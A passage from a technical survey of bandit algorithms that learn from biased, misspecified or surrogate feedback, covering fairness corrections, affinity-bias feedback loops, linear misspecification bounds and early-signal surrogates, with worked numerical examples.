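| Its true rewards are 0.4 and 0.9, and its feedback is 0.2 too low | 0.1 | 0 |
| Its true rewards are 0.2 and 0.7, and its feedback is accurate | 0 | 0.1 |

The learner gets identical feedback in both rows, so more rounds would not help it tell them apart. In general, if the true averages differ by D, the correction can increase regret by up to D per round, and total regret grows in proportion to T. Schumann and colleagues note that a user who knows the true difference could build it into the algorithm, but that choosing this offset raises further ethical questions. With more than two groups, the user also has to specify the average true reward that all the groups share.

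Schumann and colleagues typically simulated 1,000 rounds with ten actions, five of them in the biased group. They compared their algorithm with a standard confidence bound algorithm, a version of the Joseph team's fair algorithm, and a simple rule that picks a group at random and then the best action within it. The new algorithm's true regret was about as low as the standard algorithm's proxy regret. When the bias was large, both the standard algorithm and the version of the Joseph team's algorithm chose the biased group less often and had high true regret, which confirms that the Joseph team's fairness rule does not protect against biased feedback. The simple rule also had high regret, because half of the time it picked the group without the better action.

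The design of the simulations favoured the new algorithm. The researchers drew every action's true coefficients from the same distribution, so the two groups had equal true rewards apart from chance.

Schumann and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two real datasets, the COMPAS data and a survey of household income in the Philippines. On both, it came to choose each group about half of the time and earned slightly less recorded reward than the standard algorithm. They could not calculate the true regret because neither dataset contains an unbiased reward. In the Philippine data, households headed by women often have higher incomes, which the researchers attribute to the many Filipino women who work abroad. That would be a real difference in income, not a recording error, so it is unclear whether the algorithm corrected a bias or introduced one. The researchers say they used these datasets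 only for illustration.

### Measuring the bias with poor actions

Gaucher and colleagues do not need the groups to be equal on average, because the shared coefficients in their model let them measure the bias. But the actions that reveal the bias may be bad ones. The two-action example avoids this problem because both actions are reasonable choices and together determine γ and ω. With two or more features, the best-looking actions may not be enough to measure the bias.

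The next example adds a feature and a third action. The coefficients are γ = (0.5, 0.6), and the bias is still 0.1.

| Action | Features x | Group z | True reward | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The first two actions now depend on different coefficients, so the learner cannot detect the bias from their feedback alone. Action 3 makes this possible, because adding the average feedback for actions 1 and 3 cancels the first coefficient and leaves 2ω = 0.2. But each trial of action 3 earns 1.1 less than action 2 would.

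An ordinary linear bandit algorithm soon stops trying action 3, whose feedback and true reward are both low. From then on it receives only feedback of 0.6 and 0.5, and it can keep choosing action 1 forever. This can happen even if the algorithm includes ω in its model. Gaucher and colleagues point out that standard methods try only actions that might still be the best, and that their regret can therefore grow in proportion to T.

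Their own algorithm, Fair Phased Elimination, runs in phases of up to four steps and halves its target precision ε with each phase.

1. Within each group, the algorithm tries the remaining actions often enough to estimate their average feedback to within ε. It then drops every action whose estimate is more than 3ε below the best in its group. The bias cannot mislead it here, because it shifts all the actions in a group by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.
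2. It checks whether a more precise estimate of the bias would be worth the cost. If not, it stops measuring and plays the action that looks best for the remaining rounds.
3. Otherwise, it estimates the bias from a separate set of trials. These can include any action, even one that it dropped long ago.
4. It removes the estimated bias and compares the best remaining action in each group. If they differ by at least 4ε, it discards the worse group. From then on, the bias no longer matters, and the problem becomes an ordinary linear bandit within one group.

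In the third step, the algorithm picks the mixture of actions that reaches the required precision with the lowest expected regret. In the example, trying actions 1 and 3 equally often would need the fewest trials, but each trial of action 3 adds eleven times as much regret as a trial of action 1. The algorithm therefore uses action 1 about 3.3 times as often as action 3. Reducing the standard error of ω to 0.025 takes about 1,730 trials of action 1 and 520 of action 3, for a total regret of about 745. Using the two actions equally would take 800 trials of each, for a total regret of 960.

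The algorithm starts without these losses, so it initially sets its estimate for every action to the largest possible loss and updates the estimates in each phase. The early measurements may therefore use a mixture with a higher loss than the later ones.

The same figures show why the algorithm needs a stopping rule. A learner that wrongly settled on action 1 would lose 0.1 per round, so after 5,000 rounds it would have lost 500. Spending 745 to avoid that mistake would be worthwhile only if the learner had more than about 7,450 rounds to play. The rule stops the measurements once

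ε ≤ (c · log T / T)^(1/3),

where c is the estimated regret of measuring the bias with a variance of 1. For the true rewards in the example, c is 0.47. The algorithm needs to know the number of rounds T beforehand to apply this rule.

### The price of correcting the bias

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of Fair Phased Elimination over T rounds grows at most like T^(2/3), whereas the regret of an ordinary linear bandit grows like √T. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The regret per round still falls towards zero, but more slowly.

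A rough calculation explains both rates. Suppose the best actions in the two groups differ in reward by ε. The learner needs about 1/ε² trials to detect this difference. In an ordinary bandit, it can use the two actions themselves for these trials, and each trial of the worse one adds only ε to the regret, for a total of about 1/ε. Ignoring the difference would lead to regret of up to εT. Both amounts equal √T when ε = 1/√T.

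With biased feedback, the trials that help distinguish the two candidate actions may use a third action that is much worse than either. Each trial then adds a constant amount of regret, so the roughly 1/ε² trials needed add about 1/ε² in total. This equals εT, the regret from always choosing the worse candidate, when ε = 1/T^(1/3), so the regret is about T^(2/3).

The bound also contains a constant κ, which describes how hard it is to separate the bias from the effect of the features. It is the number of trials needed to estimate ω with a variance of 1 when the learner mixes the actions as well as possible and ignores what they cost. For large T, the regret is at most of order

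κ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3).

In the two-action example, κ is 1, its lowest possible value. Suppose the second action has the feature −0.6 instead of 0.6. The average feedback is then 0.5γ + ω for the first action and −0.6γ − ω for the second. A larger γ has almost the same effect on both averages as a larger ω. To cancel γ, the learner has to add six times the first average to five times the second, which also magnifies the noise. This gives κ = (6 + 5)² = 121, so the same precision requires 121 times as many trials and the regret bound is about five times as large.

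Gaucher and colleagues give this a geometric interpretation. If no line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through zero separates the features of the two groups, κ is 1. If one does, κ depends on how far the nearest action lies from it compared with the farthest. When that ratio is at its largest, it equals

(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1).

In the last example, the nearest action is 0.5 from zero and the farthest is 0.6, a ratio of 0.83, which again gives κ = 121. The constant does not have to increase with the number of features. Earlier results on partial monitoring, the general study of learners that do not observe their own rewards, already gave the T^(2/3) rate, but their bound grew with the number of features.

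A better algorithm could not avoid this rate in general. Gaucher and colleagues prove that for any κ of at least 1, any number of features from two upwards and any T of at least 64κ, there is a set of actions on which every algorithm can have a regret of at least

κ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / (8e).

With κ = 1 and a million rounds, this is about 460, so the result is more informative about the rate of growth than about the size of the loss. The requirement of two features is necessary because with only one, at most two actions can ever be the best, and trying those two reveals enough for the regret to grow like √T.

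The worst case assumes that the two groups' best actions are very close, and that they get closer as T grows. For a fixed problem, the regret grows much more slowly. Let d be the number of features, Δ the difference between the best action and the second best, and Δ_g the difference between the best actions of the two groups. The regret is then at most of order

max(d/Δ, c/Δ_g²) · log T,

where c is again the regret of measuring the bias with a variance of 1, calculated after rounding very small losses up. The first term is the usual cost of a linear bandit, and the second is the cost of finding out which group contains the best action. In the three-action example, the terms are 2/0.1 = 20 and 0.47/0.01 = 47, so measuring the bias is the harder task.

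If one group is clearly better, the bias adds little to the regret. Suppose d is still 2 and c is 1, the two best actions are in the same group and differ by 0.05, and the other group's best action is 0.5 worse. The terms are then 40 and 4. The learner identifies the better group early, and most of its regret comes from choosing between the two similar actions in that group. For some sets of actions with at least four features, Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

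The size of the bias does not appear in any of these bounds. A learner needs the same precision to compare the groups whether ω is 0.1 or 10, so a large bias is no harder to correct than a small one. This holds only if the bias shifts the feedback for everyone in a group by the same amount and each feature is worth the same in both groups. Gaucher and colleagues support the algorithm with proofs but do not test it on data.

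### Bias that grows with past selections

Learners can also change the bias in their feedback through their own choices. People tend to favour those who resemble them (affinity bias). If a company hires many people with one background, those people later sit on its hiring committees and may rate similar candidates more highly. A similar loop arises when earlier ratings influence later ones.

Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, model this with a bandit in which each action is a group of candidates with the same traits. Group i has a fixed true value μᵢ. The committee's average rating of a new hire from the group is

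μᵢ · f(share of group i among past hires).

The function f never decreases, so a group's ratings cannot fall as its share grows. The share includes a notional number of initial members, which represents the committee's bias at the start. The committee never observes μᵢ, even after hiring someone, because the same bias affects its later judgements.

Suppose f equals a group's share of past hires, and two groups have true values of 0.6 and 0.4. With equal shares, their ratings are 0.3 and 0.2, which are too low but in the right order. If the weaker group makes up 70% of past hires, its rating is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the stronger group's is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The company then hires more people from the weaker group, which raises that group's share and rating further.

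Faw and colleagues prove that a standard upper confidence bound algorithm can fall into this trap and have regret proportional to T. They also simulated two groups with these values, running each setting 60 times for 20,000 rounds. Three standard algorithms were more likely to choose the weaker group in most rounds when it started with a large share. The algorithms sometimes did this even when the initial shares strongly favoured the better group, because a few unlucky early ratings can start the same process.

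A learner that knew f exactly could remove the bias by dividing each rating by f, but this would also multiply the noise. If a group makes up 1% of past hires, the learner has to multiply that group's ratings by 100, which increases their variance 10,000-fold. In simulations, a confidence bound algorithm that allows for differences in variance had much higher regret with such corrected ratings than with true ones.

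A better method keeps the bias equal across groups. In each round, the algorithm that Faw and colleagues analyse chooses the remaining groups in turn, each the same number of times, then drops any group whose average rating in that round is too far below the best. After each round, it halves the allowed gap and makes the next round about four times as long. The groups' shares become nearly equal, so f has almost the same value for all of them and their ratings end up in the right order. For example, if the weaker group starts with 100 notional members and the stronger one with 10, then after 1,000 hires from each, their shares are 52% and 48%, and their ratings are 0.21 and 0.29.

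The algorithm does not need to know f or the initial shares, but treating groups equally takes many more trials when there are many groups. Equal treatment gives each of K groups a share of about 1/K. If f equals the share, the differences between ratings shrink by a factor of K, and detecting them takes about K² times as many trials as with unbiased ratings, or about 100 times as many for ten groups. Faw and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on f and on the differences between groups, every algorithm that performs reasonably well on all such problems needs nearly this large an increase in trials. The result holds even for an algorithm that knows f and the initial shares, so the increase comes from the feedback loop itself.

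For a fixed number of groups, the worst-case regret still grows only as √T, ignoring a logarithmic factor. It grows faster in the model of Gaucher's team because the learner may have to keep trying poor actions to measure a constant bias. Here, the learner can equalize the bias while trying only the groups that might still be best.

The remedy works because every group has the same f. If the committee also had a fixed prejudice against one group, equal shares would not remove it, and the learner would again need an assumption such as shared coefficients or equal averages. The guarantee also requires that the learner knows the number of rounds T, that T is large enough, and that the initial shares are not too unequal. Faw and colleagues say it is unclear whether any algorithm that doesn't know T can avoid regret proportional to T. The usual method of restarting with a longer horizon fails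 because the committee's composition carries over from one run to the next.

Their model also lets the committee grow without limit, so every past hire keeps influencing its ratings. Real committees are limited in size, and a version in which only the most recent hires count remains an open problem. The learner is designed to find the single best group and hire mainly from it. Faw and colleagues consider this reasonable when the groups are sets of skills but problematic when they are defined by sensitive attributes, and they suggest a contextual bandit for such cases.

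## Bandits that fit the wrong form of reward function

A bandit can settle on the wrong action even when its feedback is correct on average. In the previous section, the observed rewards were too low for one group. Here, the learner observes the true reward r* plus random noise, but no function in the family it fits equals r*. The fitted function is the proxy, and the learner uses it to estimate the rewards of actions it has rarely tried.

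Suppose a video site offers clips of 5, 10 and 15 minutes, with average satisfaction of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. The site predicts satisfaction as a linear function of clip length. The closest line is flat at 0.55, so all three lengths look equally good however much data the site collects. If it settles on the shortest or longest clips, it loses 0.1 in average satisfaction per round forever. A plain bandit algorithm that treated the three lengths as unrelated actions would soon find that 10-minute clips are best.

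### Uniform misspecification

A linear bandit describes each action by a list x of d features and predicts its reward as θ·x, a weighted sum of the features with coefficients θ. Its uniform misspecification is the smallest ε for which some θ satisfies

|r*(x) − θ·x| ≤ ε for every action x.

In the video example, ε is 0.05. A learner that knew this θ and picked the action with the highest prediction would lose at most 2ε per round, by the earlier argument about uniform closeness. But the learner has to estimate θ from rewards, which can magnify the error.

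Suppose each of 100 actions has a different feature equal to 1 and the other 99 equal to 0, and one more action has all 100 features equal to 0.1. The learner tries the first 100 actions and uses each reward as its estimate of the corresponding coefficient. If each of these rewards is 0.01 above the linear function, the prediction for the last action is too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. The error has grown by a factor of 10, the square root of the number of features.

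*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that a learner can keep the magnification to about this size by choosing carefully which actions to try. A theorem from experimental design gives a small core set of actions. The predicted reward for any other action is a weighted sum of the rewards in the core set, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most √(2d). Errors of ε in those rewards therefore shift the prediction by at most ε√(2d). For 100 features, the core set needs about 630 actions, whether the learner can choose from a thousand actions or a billion. With no noise and ε = 0.01, trying each core action once is enough to find an action whose reward is within about 0.30 of the best.

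With noise, the algorithm tries the core set repeatedly, drops every action whose predicted reward is clearly too low, and starts again with the remaining actions and twice as many trials. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order

d√T + ε√d·T.

The first term is the usual regret from learning a linear function. The second is the regret from misspecification, which doesn't shrink per round because more data averages out the noise but doesn't change the difference between r* and its closest linear function. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, each term is about 0.1 per round after a million rounds, up to constants. After 100 million rounds, the first has fallen to 0.01 per round and the second is still 0.1.

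This magnification doesn't occur in ordinary prediction. If the test cases come from the same distribution as the n training cases, Lattimore et al. put the mean squared error at order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the second term. A large error on a rare case barely changes this average. But a bandit picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which may be the action whose reward the fit overestimates most.

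### One good action among many that look alike

No algorithm can avoid the factor √d in general. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues adapt a construction by Du and co-authors (2019), which relies on the fact that a space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

Suppose each of K actions has a feature vector of length 1, and the inner product of any two different vectors lies between −ε/δ and ε/δ. One secret action, with features s, has a reward of δ, and all the others have a reward of 0. For an action with features x, the linear function δs·x predicts exactly δ if it is the secret action and a number between −ε and ε otherwise, so the misspecification is at most ε. But every wrong action returns 0, so trying one only rules out that action. The learner has to try the actions one by one, which takes (K + 1)/2 trials on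 average even without noise, and it loses δ per round until it finds the secret action.

The construction works for a hidden advantage of up to about

δ = ε√(d / (8 log K)),

which grows with √d, as the upper bound does. Lattimore and colleagues state that their regret bound is tight up to logarithmic factors when the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds.

With a million actions, 100 features and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a hidden advantage of only about 0.01. It takes 10,000 features to reach 0.1. The loss of 0.1 per round in the earlier calculation is therefore a rough worst case.

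A learner with enough rounds to try every action many times can do better by ignoring the features. A plain bandit algorithm with K actions has regret of order √(KT), with no term proportional to T. For a million actions, this is 1,000√T, compared with 100√T + 0.1T for the linear algorithm in the example. The plain bandit's bound is smaller after roughly 80 million rounds. A lender can't use this approach, though, because the same applicant rarely comes back.

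Another response is to lower the standard. Some algorithms make no assumption about the form of the reward and are guaranteed only to do about as well as the best policy the learner can express. On the video site, a policy based on a sloping line always picks the shortest or the longest clips, so a learner could meet this standard and still lose 0.1 per round.

### When nobody knows ε

If ε is known, the learner can compensate for a poor model by exploring more. But ε depends on the true reward function, and there seems to be no way to estimate it from the data. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, found an algorithm that doesn't need to be given ε.

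They start from an algorithm that sets the amount of exploration with a single number γ. With K actions, an action whose predicted reward is lower than the best prediction by an amount g gets the probability

1 / (K + γg),

and the action with the best prediction gets the rest. With ten actions, one that looks 0.1 worse than the best gets 5% of the choices if γ = 100 and 0.9% if γ = 1,000. The larger the misspecification, the smaller γ should be. A related rule covers infinitely many actions.

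Their method runs several copies of this algorithm, each tuned to a different error level. The levels are 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and so on, each equal to the previous one divided by about 2.7. A million rounds require 13 copies. A second bandit algorithm, the master, treats the copies as its actions. In each round, it picks a copy, which chooses an action and learns from the result.

The best copy may perform badly at first. The master then picks it rarely, so it gets little data and improves slowly. Foster's team designed a master whose own regret bound offsets the extra regret this causes. This works without knowing ε because ε does not appear in the part of a copy's regret that depends on how rarely the master picks it. Many other attempts to combine bandit algorithms fail because tuning the master requires knowing the best achievable regret in advance.

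The expected regret has the same order as with a known ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. The term proportional to T remains, but it now depends on the average misspecification. This is the root mean square, over all rounds, of the linear function's largest error among the actions available in each round, for the best choice of θ. If the model is off by 0.1 in 1% of rounds and exact in the others, the uniform misspecification is 0.1 but the average is 0.01. A proxy can fail badly in a few unusual contexts without much effect on the total regret.

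*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives similar guarantees without a master algorithm. Its algorithms return to a safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing regret.

### Errors that vanish at the best action

Uniform misspecification treats an error on a terrible action as seriously as an error on the best one. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, propose a condition that does not. The error for each action may be at most a fraction ρ of that action's shortfall, which is the difference between its true reward and the best one:

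|r*(x) − θ·x| ≤ ρ · (max r* − r*(x)), with ρ < 1.

They call this gap-adjusted misspecification. The table compares it with a uniform error of 0.05.

| True reward | Predictions allowed if ε = 0.05 | Predictions allowed if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (best) | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

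The uniform condition allows the second action to look better than the first. The gap-adjusted condition rules this out, although it allows larger errors in the last two rows. It requires a proxy to be exact for the best action and accurate for actions that are nearly as good, but allows large errors for poor ones. If the model has an intercept, an error that is the same for all actions is also harmless. The flat line on the video site fails even this weaker version, because it predicts the same reward for the best clips and for clips that are 0.1 worse.

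Under this condition, regret of order √T returns. Let s be the true shortfall of the chosen action and ŝ its shortfall according to the linear function. The function is correct for the best action and off by at most ρs for the chosen one, so

s ≤ ŝ + ρs, and therefore s ≤ ŝ / (1 − ρ).

The standard analysis of linear bandits limits the sum of ŝ over all rounds to order d√T, so the true regret is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times this bound. The errors that could mislead the learner shrink as its choices improve. Liu et al. prove this for LinUCB, the usual linear version of the upper confidence bound algorithm, which does not need ρ as an input.

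The proof works only for a very small ρ, because the errors also distort the estimate of θ. Liu and colleagues require ρ to be less than about 1/(8d√log T). They point out that 1/√log T is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but that figure leaves out the factor 8d. With 100 features, a million rounds and the other constants set to 1, ρ must be below about 0.0004. For an action 0.5 worse than the best, the prediction could then be off by at most 0.0002. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a different algorithm could handle any ρ below 1.

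### Errors that are small next to the gap

The two kinds of misspecification are related. Let Δ be the smallest gap, meaning the smallest difference between the best action and any worse one. If ε is less than half of Δ, a uniform error of ε satisfies the gap-adjusted condition with ρ = 2ε/Δ, once the model has an intercept. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, study this case directly and find a threshold of order

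ε = Δ/√d.

When the proxy's error is below this threshold, even magnifying it by √d cannot put a worse action ahead of the best one. The proxy may be wrong about every action, including the best one, but it must separate the best action from the runner-up by a wide margin. With 100 features (d = 100) and a smallest gap of 0.2, the threshold is 0.02, up to constants and logarithms.

A learner can still fail below the threshold if it fits the model to all its data. To be safe, its confidence margins must then include a term of order ε√n after n observations, which eventually makes them useless. Zhang's team therefore fit the model only to rounds in which the chosen action's reward was still uncertain, and the number of such rounds is limited. In all other rounds, the uncertainty is small enough that the chosen action must be within Δ of the best, so it is the best. With high probability, total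 regret is at most of order d²/Δ, however long the learner runs.

This algorithm requires Δ as an input. SupLinUCB, an older algorithm, gets the same order of regret without Δ by keeping separate datasets for different levels of uncertainty, but its constants are much larger.

Above the threshold, a version of the hidden-action construction gives problems on which every algorithm loses about Δ per round until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of actions. After that, learning is possible, but a plain bandit algorithm learns as well as any method that uses the features.

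These results locate the threshold only loosely. With 100 features, a million actions, a smallest gap of 0.2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the other constants set to 1, the guarantee for the algorithm that knows Δ requires ε to be below about 0.00003, while the proof that learning can fail applies only when ε is above about 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with 16 features, 100 actions, ε = 0.02 and a smallest gap of about 0.18. The table gives averages over eight runs of 10,000 rounds.

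| Method | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear algorithm, all data | 405 | 4.9 |
| Uncertain rounds only, cutoff 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| Uncertain rounds only, cutoff 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |
| Test for linearity, then a linear or plain bandit | 832 | 43 |

Selecting data helped when the cutoff was close to Δ/√d, which is 0.045 here, but did great harm when the cutoff was too high. The standard algorithm lost about 0.005 per round at the end, far less than its worst case of ε√d, which is 0.08. The simulation gave each action a random error of +0.02 or −0.02, and such errors probably mostly cancel.

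A second test shows how hard it can be to achieve a small ε. The learner had to pick the cat from two photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog, using 512 features from a neural network. To obtain ε = 0.01, the researchers kept only the 15% of the 25,000 photographs whose label a linear function predicted to within 0.01. Using ε = 0.5 kept 83% of the photographs, but no cutoff then gave comparable results.

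### Contexts that depend on earlier ones

Lattimore's elimination method needs a fixed set of actions, but in most applications the actions change from round to round. *Contexts can be Cheap* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2022) handles changing actions when contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For each candidate parameter θ, Hanna, Yang and Fragouli take the policy that always picks the action that would be best if θ were the true parameter, and average the features of its chosen actions over all contexts. If rewards are linear in the features, the policy's average reward is linear in these averaged features. The problem therefore reduces to an ordinary linear bandit in which each policy is a single action.

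If the distribution of contexts is unknown, the learner estimates the averages as it goes. The estimation error acts like a small additional misspecification, which the elimination method tolerates. When ε is unknown, the regret is of order d√(T log T) + ε√d·T log T. This bound holds with high probability, while the bound of Foster and colleagues holds only in expectation.

Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, extend the guarantee to contexts that depend on earlier ones, such as the position of a moving vehicle. The averaging argument fails for these contexts because the data that led the learner to a policy also carry information about the current context. They therefore withhold each reward from the learner until the earlier context has almost no influence on the current one. If that influence shrinks by a factor β per round,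 the delay is slightly more than log T/(1 − β) rounds, where T is the total number of rounds. For β = 0.8 and a million rounds, the delay is about 70 rounds.

For a fixed β, the regret has the same order as with independent contexts, including the term proportional to T. The result also requires that the learner's choices do not affect later contexts, so it would not cover a lender whose refusals change who applies next.

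Buyukkalayci and colleagues tested the method on recordings from microphones spread over a field while a vehicle drove through it for about 20 minutes. The learner chose which sensors to activate, and the reward was higher when the active sensors were close to the vehicle, a relationship that the linear model only approximated. The new algorithms had more regret than LinUCB at first and less later. The researchers looped the recordings to get enough rounds, so the test covers only one drive.

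## Early signals used in place of later outcomes

A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a drug trial may take almost as long to show whether a treatment prevents heart disease. A bandit algorithm has to choose an action for the next person before such outcomes are known, so designers often train it on a surrogate, an outcome that arrives earlier or costs less to measure, such as whether the borrower pays the first instalment or the patient's cholesterol level.

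### When a surrogate is enough

Let S be the surrogate, a the action and Y* the true outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, gave the classical criterion. A valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, this requires S to help predict Y* and to carry the action's whole effect on it:

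P(Y* | S, a) = P(Y* | S).

Among borrowers who paid the first instalment, for example, the chance of full repayment must not depend on the terms of the loan. The average outcome of an action is then

E[Y* | a] = sum over s of P(S = s | a) · E[Y* | S = s].

If an early signal S is yes-or-no and "yes" goes with better outcomes, the action that produces "yes" more often is also the better action. A signal with more than two values needs rescaling first, because it can rank three results correctly and still misrank actions that produce those results with different probabilities.

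The surrogate index, proposed by Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), does this rescaling and combines several surrogates. Analysts use historical data to predict Y* from the early outcomes and people's features, then compare actions by their average prediction. The comparison is correct under three conditions:

- Among people with the same features, the early outcomes carry the action's whole effect on Y*.
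- The relationship between the early outcomes and Y* is the same in the historical data as in the new experiment.
- The experiment assigns actions at random, or at least only on the basis of recorded features.

An experimenter can guarantee the third condition by design. The first two concern outcomes that have not happened yet.

### A surrogate that ranks two actions wrongly

Suppose a lender tries two repayment plans on 1,000 borrowers each, one starting with a small instalment and the other with equal instalments throughout. Nobody who misses the first instalment goes on to repay the loan.

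| | Small first instalment | Equal instalments |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who pay the first instalment | 900 | 800 |
| Borrowers who repay in full | 600 | 700 |
| Share of first-instalment payers who repay in full | 67% | 87.5% |

Across all 2,000 borrowers, paying the first instalment has a correlation of 0.57 with full repayment, and the correlation is also positive within each plan. But a bandit trained on first instalments ends up always choosing the first plan, which yields 0.1 fewer full repayments per round than the best plan. The first plan's initial instalment is small and easy to pay, so paying it is weaker evidence that the borrower will repay in full.

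A surrogate index doesn't correct this if the lender fits it to both plans together. It gives everyone who paid the first instalment a 76% chance of repaying, and so predicts repayment rates of 69% and 61% for the two plans, when the true rates are 60% and 70%. Fitting it separately for each plan would work, but it would require final outcomes for both plans, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

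### Checking a surrogate before using it

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, propose a series of checks for companies that use bandits to choose marketing messages. The goal is a purchase or booking weeks later, and the surrogate is an early response to the message. The checks use a log of messages sent at random:

1. Do the messages with a higher average surrogate also have a higher average outcome?
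2. Does a contextual bandit do better than always sending the best single message?
3. Does the surrogate provide enough signal for the bandit to learn quickly?
4. Do the error margins reflect how little of the log matches the new policy?
5. How long will it take before a live test can show a result?

The first check would expose the lender's problem because it compares averages across actions instead of outcomes across people. In one simulation, the surrogate's correlation with the outcome was 0.77 across individuals but −1.0 across actions. Choosing actions by the surrogate gave an outcome 50% worse than choosing at random.

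A surrogate can correlate positively with the outcome it stands in for and still produce a poor policy. In a test on forest data, Lee and colleagues used a classifier's confidence as the surrogate and trained the classifier with increasing weight on rare classes. At one setting, the resulting policy was 27% less accurate than the best fixed action, although the correlation was still positive both across individuals (0.32) and across actions (0.21). They treat a clearly negative correlation as a reason to stop, and a positive one only as grounds for a live test.

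The third check concerns learning speed. In another simulation, two surrogates favoured the same action, but one was visible after every message and the other after only a tenth of them. A bandit trained on the whole log at once did equally well with either. When the researchers replayed the log step by step, as a bandit would receive it in use, the bandit with the more frequent surrogate was 50 percentage points ahead early on.

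The other checks help readers avoid misreading the results. A contextual policy can beat random choice without personalising anything. In a simulation where context had no effect on the outcome, one did so by 11.6%, solely by avoiding the worse messages. Error margins can also mislead, because a policy that picks one of K messages matches the choice in a random log only about 1/K of the time. Some methods fill in the missing outcomes with a prediction model, which makes their estimates look too precise. On real clicks from a fashion retailer, one such method gave an interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474 for a policy whose true click rate was 0.00420.

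Lee and colleagues also describe a marketplace whose bandit learned from same-day responses. Users who responded were more likely to buy later, but messages that drew more responses tended to be followed by fewer purchases (rank correlation about −0.8). This is weak evidence because there were only five messages. A later test with a different surrogate showed no overall business gain, which they attribute to the messages being too similar for any reward to make a difference.

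### Learning from incomplete outcomes

A learner can use early signals to predict the true outcome, and keep track of how uncertain the prediction is, instead of replacing the outcome with a surrogate. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for podcast recommendations at Spotify. The reward is the number of days a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A new show has no complete outcomes for its first two months, when good recommendations matter most.

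Their model describes each show by a list θ of 60 averages, one for the engagement on each day. It works as follows:

- Data on earlier shows provide a starting belief about θ, including how engagement on early days relates to engagement on later ones.
- Each new day of listening updates the belief about the whole list, so ten days of data also change the prediction for day 60.
- For every recommendation, the algorithm draws a random θ for each show from its current beliefs and picks the show with the highest implied reward. This method, Thompson sampling, keeps trying shows whose long-term appeal is still uncertain.

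The model separates differences between shows from differences between listeners of the same show. It can therefore avoid the lender's mistake if the historical data cover enough different actions. If listening to earlier shows had usually dropped off after a strong first week, the model would predict less later listening for a new show with a strong first week.

Suppose the correlation across shows between early and final engagement is 0.8, and thousands of people have started a new show but none has reached day 60. Under the model's assumption of normal distributions, the early data reduce the standard deviation of the belief about the final average to √(1 − 0.8²), or 60% of its original value. Reducing it further requires waiting for later data, however many new listeners start the show.

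The same ratio appears in the regret bound. In round t, the expected regret per user is at most

exp(−V) · σ · √(2K log K / (σ²/v + n)),

plus a small rounding error. Here K is the number of shows, σ² the variance of rewards among listeners of one show, v the variance of average rewards across shows, and n the number of users whose full outcome is available. V is the information that incomplete outcomes add about a show's average reward, calculated as if every past user had received that show. In the example, exp(−V) is 0.6, so early signals reduce the bound by 40% before any full outcome arrives. With a correlation of 1, the algorithm learns as if there were no delay, and with a correlation of 0 the early signals have no value.

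Zhang and colleagues fitted the starting beliefs to 200 podcasts from late 2021 and tested the predictions on 200 from early 2022. The predictions were fairly accurate after ten days of listening. The researchers also report large benefits in a live experiment at Spotify, which now uses the approach in production. The method depends on new shows resembling old ones. If a new format attracted listeners early and lost them later, the predictions would be too high until enough later data arrived.

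### Using slow feedback to choose between policies

Rare long-term feedback may be enough to choose among a few policies even when it is too scarce to train one from scratch. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, therefore divide learning into levels. The lower level uses plentiful short-term feedback, such as clicks, to learn a family of policies. The upper level uses slow feedback, such as whether users return the following week, to choose one of them for each type of user.

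One way to create the family of policies is to modify a policy trained on clicks, for example by moving certain kinds of video up the ranking. The other is to train policies on different mixtures of short-term signals. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, the lower level learned 49 well and left one for the upper level to adjust, which reduced the long-term data needed by about 98%. That figure excludes the short-term data, which are much easier to collect.

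Rastogi and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- In five-turn conversations, the upper level chose how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness for each type of user. Language models played the users and rated their satisfaction.
- In a simulated restaurant adviser, the levels chose a specialised agent, the randomness of its answers and the balance between relevance and variety.
- In a video recommender built on data from the Kuaishou app, the upper level chose which group of videos to promote to each user. The researchers simulated the rate at which users returned.

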